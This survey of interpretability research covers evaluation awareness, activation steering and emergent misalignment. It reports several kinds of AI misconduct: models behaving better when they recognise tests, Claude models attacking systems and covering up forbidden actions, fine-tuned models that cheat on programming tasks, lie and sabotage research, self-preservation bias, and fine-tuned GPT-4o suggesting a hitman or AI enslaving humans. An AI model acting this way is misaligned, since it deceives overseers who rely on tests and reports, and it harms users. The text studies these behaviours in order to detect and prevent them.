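Their main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behaviour in a set of tests, partly because it recognised that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. They had found the direction using a single pair of contrasting prompts and did not need to understand the rest of the model. Features from a sparse autoencoder worked no better.

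Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change in December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team's work is now meant to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, and the company increasingly needs partial answers. Claude models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and what in its situation led to the decision.

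Tools that translate activations into text look more promising for this purpose. A natural language autoencoder, the kind of tool that revealed Claude's unspoken awareness of being evaluated, uses two copies of a language model. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the two together and rewarded accurate rebuilding. In one benchmark, AI agents with this tool investigated a deliberately misaligned model better than agents without it.

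Such descriptions are easier to read than an attribution graph, but the training doesn't directly reward accuracy. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post critical of the new approach, warns that the describing model can hallucinate the thoughts that someone is trying to monitor. Anthropic already runs monitors that use such tools, though Lindsey's team considers them too unreliable to be a main safeguard.

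### The case for the fuller programme

Google DeepMind calls full reverse engineering one bet among several and does not want everyone to abandon it. Some critics think the company still undervalues basic science. A commenter on the announcement argued that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by its likely effects within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. A third pointed out that curiosity also drove much of the AI progress that people now worry about, so it isn't a safe guide to what is worth studying.

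The choice depends partly on which questions people need to answer. Researchers know which hidden goal they planted in a proxy task, so they can check whether a tool finds it. The tool may still miss other hidden goals, so the task can't show that the model has none. Amodei's proposed scanner would need to rule out problems such as hidden goals. A method that gives insight into a quarter of selected prompts can't do that, and neither can a lens that shows only what a model could put into words.

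A fuller account may be getting easier to produce, however. The Anthropic team needed hours of human work for each graph in 2025, whereas the agents in Goodfire's study wrote and tested neuron descriptions automatically. Cammarata expects this kind of research to become fast and routine. Describing every neuron would still not explain how neurons work together in a long task, and the number of neurons involved in each token rises with model size. But a team could at least measure how much of a model its descriptions cover, and how the model's behaviour changes when simulations built from those descriptions replace the real neurons.

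## Steering a model through its internal activations

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activations while it runs, without retraining it or rewording the prompt. For example, researchers subtracted a direction linked to test recognition from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations. The method usually needs less data than fine-tuning and takes little compute to apply, but it is much less reliable than its early demonstrations suggested.

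### Making and adding a steering vector

To make a steering vector, researchers collect two sets of texts that differ in one property, such as positive and negative restaurant reviews. They run the model on both sets, record the activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

v = (average activation on positive reviews) − (average activation on negative reviews)

While the model generates text, researchers replace each activation h at a chosen layer with h + αv, where v is the steering vector. α sets the strength of the change, and a negative α reverses its direction.

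Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the positive reviews give (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the negative ones give (1, −2) and (3, 0). The averages are (2, 3) and (2, −1), so v is (0, 4). The first number varies from review to review, but its average is the same in both sets, so it cancels out.

The model now reads "The soup was", which gives the activation (3, −1). For simplicity, let each token's logit be the dot product of the activation and that token's vector, which is (2, −1) for "cold", (2, 1) for "tasty" and (0, 3) for "joy".

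| α | Activation | "cold" | "tasty" | "joy" | Most likely token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, −1) | 7 | 5 | −3 | "cold" (88%) |
| 0.5 | (3, 1) | 5 | 7 | 3 | "tasty" (87%) |
| 2 | (3, 7) | −1 | 13 | 21 | "joy" (over 99.9%) |

A moderate push changes the opinion but keeps the sentence grammatical. At α = 2, the added vector outweighs the prompt's contribution, and the model picks the most positive word even if it doesn't fit the sentence. It will probably do the same at the next step, because the vector is still there.

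The right α depends on the size of the activations, which varies between layers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) therefore describes scaling the vector to the layer's average activation size. Researchers have found usable vectors for truthfulness, refusal, sentiment and character traits. They call the vectors for character traits persona vectors.

### The linear representation hypothesis

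It is not obvious that one fixed vector should work on every prompt. The usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features as directions in the space of activations. If w is the direction of a feature, its strength is w·h, and steering changes this to:

w·h + α(w·v)

The second term doesn't depend on the prompt, so the vector should strengthen the feature by the same amount for every prompt. Features whose directions are at right angles to v should not change.

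The idea became popular through older networks that turned single words into vectors. In some of them, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out that success on such analogies depended on the test. One well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in an early collection but fewer than 30% in a larger one. In language models, researchers have since found directions for sentiment, political leaning, and the latitude and longitude of places. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that superposition leaves room for exponentially many features even if the model must also read each one linearly.

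There are also clear counterexamples. Some models place the days of the week on a circle, where the step from Monday to Tuesday points in nearly the opposite direction to the step from Thursday to Friday, so no single vector can mean "one day later". Other models arrange numbers in a spiral when they add. Researchers also found a linear map from countries to their capitals but none from companies to their chief executives, apparently because companies and their chief executives appear together less often in the training text.

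So not all features are directions, and the weaker claim that some are is almost impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues want researchers to test one model, layer, feature and set of texts at a time, and to state whether they are claiming that a linear probe can read the feature or that the model uses it. Steering depends on the model using the feature, but most probing studies test only whether a probe can read it.

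Theory doesn't yet help much with steering, because the main proofs that training favours linear features apply to a model's last layer, while steering tends to work best in the middle layers. In one 28-layer model, it worked best at the 15th layer.

### Golden Gate Claude and AxBench

Anthropic gave the best-known demonstration of this kind of steering in 2024. Its researchers had trained a sparse autoencoder on Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature that represented the Golden Gate Bridge. When they turned this feature up, the model's answers shifted towards the bridge, and people called the result Golden Gate Claude.

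Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) explain in *Steering LLMs?* that the method sets the feature to a chosen value c, which is slightly different from adding a fixed vector. If the feature's current strength is f and its direction is d, this amounts to replacing the activation h with h + (c − f)d, so the change is smaller when the feature is already active.

The demonstration showed that the feature affected what the model wrote, but not that steering was a better way to make it write about a bridge than asking it to. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting for 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, which are open models from Google. The concepts came from the published labels of sparse autoencoder features. For each concept, another language model wrote 72 responses that included it, and the Gemma model's ordinary responses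 served as contrast.

Each method then had to bring the concept into answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each vector, chose the best on half of the instructions and reported results on the other half. They also tested how well most of the methods could detect a concept in a text.

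| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained edit to activations) | not tested | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with few parameters) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained vector) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
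| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting won easily, although even its score was less than half of the maximum. LoReFT came second and also edits activations, so editing activations can't by itself explain why steering is weak. LoReFT trains a more flexible edit directly on the desired responses, while a difference in means is computed without regard to what the model will write. The probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst ways to steer, which illustrates the distinction that Lee and colleagues draw.

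More strength did not help. For every steering method, a larger α made the model worse at following the instruction.

### Whether the gap has closed

Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that poor labels were limiting how well sparse autoencoders could steer models. An automated system had labelled the features, and Wu and colleagues themselves warned that such labels tend to describe particular words and miss broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen relabelled features of Gemma-2-9B by matching them to tags, such as "baseball", that users had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. It still scored below prompting, which also improved with the simpler labels.

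The comparison is somewhat biased in the autoencoder's favour because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, and screened out features with little effect on the output. Their result therefore shows that some features steer well, but it is weak evidence about a typical feature. When they steered with random features and the original labels, the scores were close to those in AxBench, so the improvement seems to come from the new labels and the selection.

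The judge is another source of doubt, because Jørgensen and Hansen found cases where it gave a concept score of zero to text that was plainly about the concept. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and don't recommend the method for products.

In AxBench, the gap between prompting and ReFT-r1 widened with model size. Prompting's score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while ReFT-r1's fell from 0.57 to 0.52. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but prompting could plausibly keep improving, since developers train models to follow instructions but not to respond well to added vectors.

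### Vectors that backfire

A second problem is that steering can work on average but backfire on many individual inputs. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) measured the effect of steering on each input separately and found many datasets in which the vector pushed almost half of the inputs the wrong way. Much of the variation came from how the questions presented their answer options. A vector can pick up incidental features like this from its training texts. If all the positive reviews in the earlier example had also been longer than the negative ones, v would have represented some length as well as some enthusiasm.

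Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for ways to predict which behaviours a vector can steer. Using 36 sets of two-choice questions and Llama 2 7B Chat, Braun took the difference in activations for each contrasting pair and measured how closely it aligned with the average difference. For example, if two pairs give the differences (1, 3) and (−1, 3), their average is (0, 3), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. The differences (3, 1) and (−3, 1) average to (0, 1), but each has a similarity of only 0.32 with it, because most of each difference cancels out in the average.

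Steering was more reliable for behaviours with higher agreement and for those whose two sets of activations overlapped less along v. Braun concludes that steering fails when no single direction approximates the behaviour well. This fits the counterexamples to the linear hypothesis, though muddled training pairs could also lower the agreement.

A fixed vector also pushes inputs that need no pushing. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, describe a remedy borrowed from control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and thermostats. A linear probe acts as a sensor, with the reading z = w·h + b, and the user sets an allowed range for z. If the reading is too low, the method adds the smallest correction that brings it back to the lower limit:

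u = (z_min − z) w / ‖w‖²

The correction lowers a reading above the range to the upper limit and leaves a reading inside the range unchanged. In the soup example, if the sensor reads the second number and the range is 1 to 3, the correction would change (3, −1) to (3, 1) and leave (3, 2) unchanged.

The same check runs again at later layers. On Llama 3 8B, this method reduced negativity while keeping the text about as natural as before, and on a model that controls a robot, it slowed the movements without lowering the success rate. The method guarantees that the reading ends up inside the range at each corrected layer, but not that the text will match the reading. The AxBench probe shows that a good sensor can be a poor means of steering.

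### Measuring steerability

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, separately measure side effects that AxBench's three scores would not reveal, such as a model making a text more formal when asked only to make it longer. They score each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. A request to rewrite a text is then a move from a source point z₀ to a goal z*, and the model's output is a point ẑ.

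The steering error is the distance between ẑ and z*. Chang and colleagues split it into two parts:

- Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, divided by the distance requested.
- Orthogonality is the error at right angles to that direction, divided by the distance the text actually moved. This is the measure of side effects.

Suppose a text starts at (0.3, 0.3) for difficulty and formality, and the user wants it at (0.7, 0.3), harder to read but no more formal. The model produces a text at (0.6, 0.7). The steering error is 0.41 and the miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. The orthogonality is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, because most of the change was in formality, which the user had not asked to change.

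Chang and colleagues tested prompting on 2,048 such requests, spread evenly over the space of goals so that unusual combinations counted as much as common ones. Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing goals at random, and a median orthogonality of 0.718. Larger models were better calibrated but had almost as many side effects. When asked for harder text, the model also made it more formal, and it did worst on requests that went against this pattern.

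Reinforcement learning with the steering error as the penalty cut an 8-billion-parameter model's average error from 0.300 to 0.119 on a simpler version of the task with two qualities, but it did not reduce side effects. Before this training, the model had copied the source text unchanged in 13% of cases, which avoids side effects because nothing is altered. Calculating these measures doesn't require access to activations, so researchers could also apply them to steering vectors.

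### Reachable and controllable outputs

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) uses two definitions from control theory to address whether a request can succeed at all. An output value, such as a formality score of 0.3, is reachable from a given starting text if some sequence of inputs produces it. A model is controllable on a set of values if it can reach all of them from every starting text. A weaker version requires this only for a stated share of starting texts.

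Nobody can try every input, so they sample. They divide the possible values into N bins, and choose an acceptable risk of error δ and a probability p below which they ignore a bin. The number of samples must be at least:

m = max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

For ten bins, 104 samples give 95% confidence of hitting every bin that random inputs reach at least 5% of the time (p = 0.05).

A second theorem gives the number of starting texts needed. With the two error settings at 0.05, it takes 57 starting texts to estimate which values at least 90% of them can reach. The risk of error adds up over 57 separate estimates, so each estimate has to be stricter. With 180 samples per starting text, the whole test takes 10,260 conversations and has an overall confidence of about 90%.

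These guarantees don't require knowledge of the model's internals. They hold only if the samples are independent, the measured quantity is bounded, and the inputs, starting texts and measuring tool stay the same. An "unreachable" value is one that the sampled inputs rarely produce. A carefully designed attack might still reach it, so a test with ordinary prompts can't rule out a dangerous output.

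Cheng and colleagues mostly steered by prompting. They asked three small models for stories with a given formality and told them after each attempt whether the story was too formal or too informal. After five turns, none of the models could reach the full range of formality from 90% of starting texts. With five examples in the first prompt, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B still couldn't.

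The definition also requires only that the model reach the target value at some point, whereas full control would mean staying close to it. Very few of these results come near full control. The stories often overshot the target, even though the feedback included both the requested score and the one achieved.

### Making a model act as if nobody were testing it

The most developed practical use of steering is in safety testing. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that linear probes could separate test prompts from real ones in Llama 3.3 70B and identified current safety tests as tests.

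Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, tried steering on a model with a known hidden behaviour, which they had trained into it. The model added type hints (notes on what kind of data a program handles) to Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. It also treated references to "Wood Labs" as a sign of evaluation. de la Fuente, in a summary posted on LessWrong, explains that further training taught the model to rely on this sign even when the user said it was deployed. A steering vector still overrode the sign and made the model act as if it were deployed.

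Hua and colleagues built the vector from the original model, before any of this training, so it can't have encoded the link with type hints. A general direction for "this is a test" was enough, which is encouraging for evaluators who don't know what hidden behaviors a model might have.

Anthropic uses the technique to test models before releasing them. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers steered tests in honeypot scenarios, which tempt a model to misbehave, and in longer audits. By February 2026, Anthropic had added tests of deception, sycophancy and knowledge of biology. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary, reports that suppressing Claude Mythos Preview's awareness of being tested made it cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

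The increase in cooperation has at least two possible explanations. The model may have been behaving well because it suspected a test, or the vector may have made it less cautious generally. Comparing the result with random vectors of the same size would help distinguish these explanations, as would applying the vector to prompts the model already takes to be real. Even if the first explanation is right, the experiment shows what the model does in an altered state, but not how often it would enter that state without the vector.

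A reassuring result is ambiguous as well, because the vector may have removed only part of the awareness. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) handles this better than most by steering in both directions. Suppressing awareness did not increase the measured bias in either of the two models the researchers could steer. Increasing awareness in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B cut the bias from 56.7% to 39.9%. Awareness can evidently change this model's answers, so the lack of an effect from suppressing it suggests that the model had little awareness to suppress.

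### Whether successful steering is evidence of understanding

Amo Alonso and Pavone don't think control requires much understanding. Engineers keep jet engines and chemical plants within safe limits by measuring a few important quantities and correcting them, without fully analyzing the system. If this approach also works for language models, successful steering doesn't by itself show that anyone understands them.

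Steering can still support the narrower claim that a feature's label is right. When Jørgensen and Hansen chose features only because they were active in posts with a certain tag, turning those features up usually made the model write about the tag's subject. This is good evidence for the labels, and better evidence than a list of texts that activate the feature.

The meaning of a vector is often less clear than that of a feature for baseball. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that vectors for sycophancy and for scheming increased one model's awareness of being evaluated by similar amounts. A researcher who had tried only the scheming vector might have concluded that scheming was specially connected to evaluation awareness. Braun found that seven ways of writing the training prompts produced vectors that pointed in different directions but steered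 about equally well, so it would be a mistake to call any one of them the model's representation of the behaviour.

Steering vectors pass a form of the intervention test for an explanation but do poorly on the other three tests. They don't cover how the model computes a feature or what later layers do with it, and researchers have to find them again for each model. They also support only vague predictions. With a vector for positive sentiment, researchers can predict only that the text will become more positive, and many kinds of interference could do that. The swaps in the Dallas experiment were a stricter test, because each had to produce one particular city.

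## Why training on a narrow task can change a model's general behaviour

Unlike a steering vector, which affects a model only while someone applies it, fine-tuning changes the model's weights. It sometimes also changes behaviour that has no obvious connection with the training examples. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which a model that has learned to do one narrow task badly also gives malicious answers to unrelated questions. Betley and others first reported it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes further experiments.

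### The insecure code experiment

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that consisted only of code with a security flaw. None of the requests mentioned security. One program, for example, copied a file and then gave everyone permission to change the copy. As the researchers expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests.

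They then asked it eight open questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do if it were ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones. The original model never gave misaligned answers, but the fine-tuned model did 20% of the time. It suggested hiring a hitman when a user complained about her husband, and it wrote that AI should enslave humans. The rate rose to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1 and was close to zero in weaker models. These rates apply to questions chosen to reveal the problem, so they don't show how often it would appear in ordinary use.

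The most informative control used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for code with security flaws, for example to teach a class. This training did not lead to similar misalignment. The flawed code therefore can't be the whole cause, and Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent implied by the assistant's answers is what matters. Insecure code is a helpful answer when the user wants it for a lesson, but not when the user hasn't asked for it and isn't told about the flaws.

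Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned. Models trained to stop refusing harmful requests complied with such requests but did not become misaligned either. The insecure-code model, by contrast, usually still refused explicit requests for harm but gave harmful answers to people who had not asked for anything harmful.

The effect does not depend on safety training. The researchers also fine-tuned a model that had been through only pretraining. It answered every question with code, so they placed the questions inside a small web application. The model then gave misaligned answers at a high rate, though some were hard to distinguish from ordinary insecure code. Stopping training early does not solve the problem. In an open model from Alibaba, misalignment became measurable at around step 40, after the model had begun learning to write insecure code but long before it stopped improving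 at that task.

### Characters learned in pretraining

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed that training GPT-4o on bad advice in any of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, also produced misalignment. After training on bad advice about cars, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions that included robbing a bank. The researchers then looked for the cause inside the model.

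Their method compares a model's features before and after fine-tuning:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations.
2. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test questions and picked out the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most.
3. They turned each of these up in the original model and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers, limiting the strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.
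4. They turned the same features down in the misaligned models to see whether the behaviour receded.

The most powerful feature, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona, was most active on text in which morally questionable characters speak and on jailbreak prompts that tell a model to play a role. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in its activation also distinguished every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

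One proposed explanation is that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, some of them unpleasant. When the model is fine-tuned on bad advice, strengthening a character who gives such advice makes the training examples more probable and so lowers the loss. But that character also has other habits, which then appear in conversations about other subjects.

Reinforcement learning gave similar results. When a grader rewarded reasoning models for incorrect answers, the models became misaligned, even though a score carries far less information than thousands of written examples. This suggests the broad misalignment was already easy to produce. Some of these models also mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their chains of thought.

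Other groups have supported parts of this account in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found that fine-tuning four open models strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened those for safety and for being an assistant. Steering aligned models with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining.

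Researchers found most of these features only after a model had become misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a set of persona directions before training any misaligned model, and compares interventions on those directions with interventions on random ones. This is better evidence that the personas exist before the narrow training.

The ten features still leave much of the behaviour unexplained. The toxic persona makes the model recommend crimes without making it less accurate, whereas a feature for satire makes it give wrong answers. Each fine-tuning dataset produced its own mixture of bad behaviour, which no single feature reproduced. Wang and colleagues think that explaining how the features interact may require tracing circuits.

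### Why training does not stay narrow

A model could in principle learn to write insecure code and remain harmless otherwise. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that models can learn the narrow task alone, but that the general solution, in which they become misaligned more broadly, is measurably more stable and more efficient.

Training might favour the general solution because it is more efficient. A model that already represents harmful advice needs only one change to give it about everything. To give harmful advice only about medicine, the model needs the same change plus something that switches the harmful advice off for other subjects. If all the training examples are about medicine, learning that switch does not reduce the loss.

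In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule but found no strong runs that kept the model better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. This fits the idea that the general solution is easy to find, but a handful of schedules on one fine-tuning task can't rule out the alternatives. They also found that fine-tuning shifted activations for training and test prompts in similar directions, as expected if the model has learned one general change.

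The persona account, in which a model learns characters during pretraining, would explain why one small change can affect so many answers at once. Efficiency would then explain why training makes that change when a more limited one would also fit the data.

### Training as evidence about a character

Anthropic's persona selection model (2026) treats training as evidence about which character the model should play. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, call it a useful framework for understanding language models. One way to make the idea precise is with Bayes' rule, which also appeared in the theory of in-context learning:

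P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × P(examples | character)

Suppose a malicious assistant starts out 10,000 times less likely than a careful one. On an ordinary request, the malicious assistant writes insecure code 90% of the time and the careful one 1% of the time. Each insecure answer multiplies the odds of the malicious assistant by 90, so after three, the malicious assistant is about 73 times as likely as the careful one. If the user had asked for insecure code to teach a class, both assistants would have supplied it and the odds would not have changed, which matches the result of the teaching control.

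A careless programmer would write insecure code as often as a malicious one, but would not want to enslave anyone. If careless characters were initially four times as common as malicious ones, fine-tuning would preserve that ratio, and the model might give malicious answers 20% of the time. But different starting odds could be chosen to fit any other rate equally well. The framework will make numerical predictions only when researchers can measure how probable each character is before fine-tuning.

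Some cases are also hard to explain by bad intentions. Fine-tuning a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, can cause misalignment. Perhaps text about people with odd tastes also tends to portray them as contrary or hostile, but this is an explanation after the fact.

Harmful fine-tuning might change a model's behaviour by damaging its ability to keep characters distinct, rather than by selecting a particular character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes an experiment to separate the two possibilities. Researchers would fine-tune a model on harmful data while also training it to answer questionnaires as various characters the same way it did before. If the assistant still turned malicious while the other characters stayed distinct, the damage would not be necessary for misalignment.

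### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona account and argue that misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data. They took 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. For each one, they recorded the activations h of the model before fine-tuning and measured their distance from c, the average activation over the fine-tuning prompts:

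distance = 1 − cos(h, c)

After fine-tuning, the models tended to give more harmful answers to prompts closer to the training data. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, the average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. A value of −1 would mean that harm always fell as distance grew.

The figure makes individual prompts look more predictable than they are. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the variation between prompts. They also reported the layer with the highest correlation, although the pattern held in many other layers. For the three datasets of bad advice, prompts that left more freedom in how to answer tended to be closer to the training data, so that freedom may explain some of the effect. It can't explain the result for insecure code,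 where freedom and distance were not strongly related.

The format of the data matters as well. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as requests to complete a program, keeping the content the same, and did the reverse for insecure code. Code-formatted data produced less misalignment, and changing the format cut the rate by 52.5% on average. Betley and colleagues had already found that the format of the answers matters too, as the model trained on insecure code was more likely to give misaligned answers when asked to write them in Python.

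Earlier work had reported that models trained on different harmful datasets develop nearly the same misalignment direction, computed from average activations much as steering vectors are. Li and colleagues found that this holds only for some pairs of datasets:

| Model | Datasets compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
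| Qwen | medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |

Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice increased its misalignment, while removing the model's own misalignment direction reduced it. This suggests that a single misalignment direction may not work for monitoring all models.

A weaker version of the persona account is still possible. Li and colleagues found that a model told in its prompt to play an evil character shows no relation between harm and distance, so fine-tuning does not simply switch the model to a new character in every conversation. But a character could become more active the more a prompt resembles the training data. OpenAI's toxic persona feature was active after training on insecure code as well as on bad advice, which suggests that some features are shared even when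 the average directions differ. An average direction also reflects format and subject matter, which could hide a common component.

### Preventing or reversing the change

If training on bad examples strengthens an unwanted character, developers might prevent this with inoculation prompting, which changes the instructions so that they account for the bad behaviour instead. In a talk reported in Long Yue's *Anthropic合伙人* (2026), on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Chloe Lubinski of Anthropic described an experiment in which researchers repeatedly rewarded a partly trained model for cheating on programming tasks. The model became broadly misaligned, and began to lie and to try to sabotage research. When the researchers repeated the training but told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated on the tasks but did not become broadly misaligned.

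This turns the teaching control into a method. It confines the bad behaviour without removing it, so developers would still have to deal with the cheating. They also have to know which bad behaviour the training might reward, because the instruction has to permit that behaviour.

In 2025, Chen and others used persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as being evil, to check training data. They measure how much further along the vector a training example's answer lies than the answer the model would have given itself. A dataset with large differences in this direction is likely to strengthen the trait, so developers can flag it before training.

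They also add the evil vector to the activations while the model trains on the bad examples, and remove it afterwards. Suppose the examples would push the activations two units along the vector. If the researchers add those two units themselves, changing the weights to produce the same push does little to reduce the loss. As with inoculation prompting, something outside the weights already accounts for the bad answers. Chen and others found that this method largely preserved the model's scores on MMLU, the set of exam questions used to test Chinchilla, whereas suppressing a trait by steering after training could lower them.

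Developers can also retrain a model that has already become misaligned. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. Its misalignment rate fell to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5%.

This is a large effect for so little training, but the retraining did not fully restore the original model. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The health advice seems mainly to have stopped the misbehaviour from spreading to other subjects, without undoing what the model had learned about code.

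Keeping bad examples out of the data, the obvious alternative, does not always work. Engels and Nanda found that data can pass screening and still have such effects. The proportion of bad examples also matters. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but for code the figure was 75%. They warn that these are not safe limits, since deliberately poisoned data can have an effect in much smaller amounts.

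Developers can also try to improve how good behaviour spreads. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes first training models to understand the document that sets out how they should behave, then training them to follow it. According to Anthropic, the first step improves how models generalise from the second. Unlike reweighting data to strengthen a particular circuit, this method has developers specify a character and leave the circuits to the training.

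### Whether anyone can predict the next case

Nobody seems to have predicted emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to anticipate it. Researchers therefore developed their explanations after the result was known, and the harder test is whether those explanations can predict other results.

Researchers have had some success with prediction in cases already known to be harmful. Li and colleagues could rank prompts by risk using measurements made before fine-tuning, and Zhang and colleagues predicted later alignment scores from earlier activations. Li and colleagues also tested prompts that they had paraphrased or added random words to. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned models' earlier scores predicted how the answers would change, with reasonable correlations across models, but distance alone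 did not. Fitting that direction requires results from a model that has already gone wrong, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to start the training.

Wang and colleagues came closer to an early warning. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the misalignment score was still zero. It was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming problems, which scored zero on the main test but was more deceptive on others. But the researchers had to fine-tune the models before they could measure the feature's activity, and they already knew which feature to watch.

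Wang and colleagues also tried to find the important features without the test questions, by comparing activations only on the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcastic persona features were among the 100 features whose activation had risen most. An auditor could perhaps have picked them out by reading the features' descriptions, but would not know which of the 100 mattered for an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour. The researchers also do not know how well the next step, finding which features cause the behaviour, would work without test questions.

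Persona vectors can give a warning before training, but only for traits that someone has thought to measure. The best prediction of a new case may be the one behind inoculation prompting, that bad behaviour won't spread if the model is given permission for it during training. The teaching control suggested this for training on written examples of insecure code, and it also held for reinforcement learning when the fault was cheating. The prediction covers whether misalignment will spread, but not how much.

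Reinforcement learning may need its own theory, because the training data comes from the model's own attempts, and the mix of attempts changes during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework is meant to replace qualitative arguments about why traits spread with quantities that researchers can compare.

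Anthropic treats the problem as unsolved. In his December 2026 statement, Lindsey says the company increasingly needs interpretability for tasks such as anticipating how training will shape a model's alignment, and his team's plans include basic research on generalisation. Researchers could test the existing accounts directly by repeating the survey with datasets that nobody has yet trained on. Supporters of each account would first predict which datasets will cause broad misalignment, on which prompts and at what rate.
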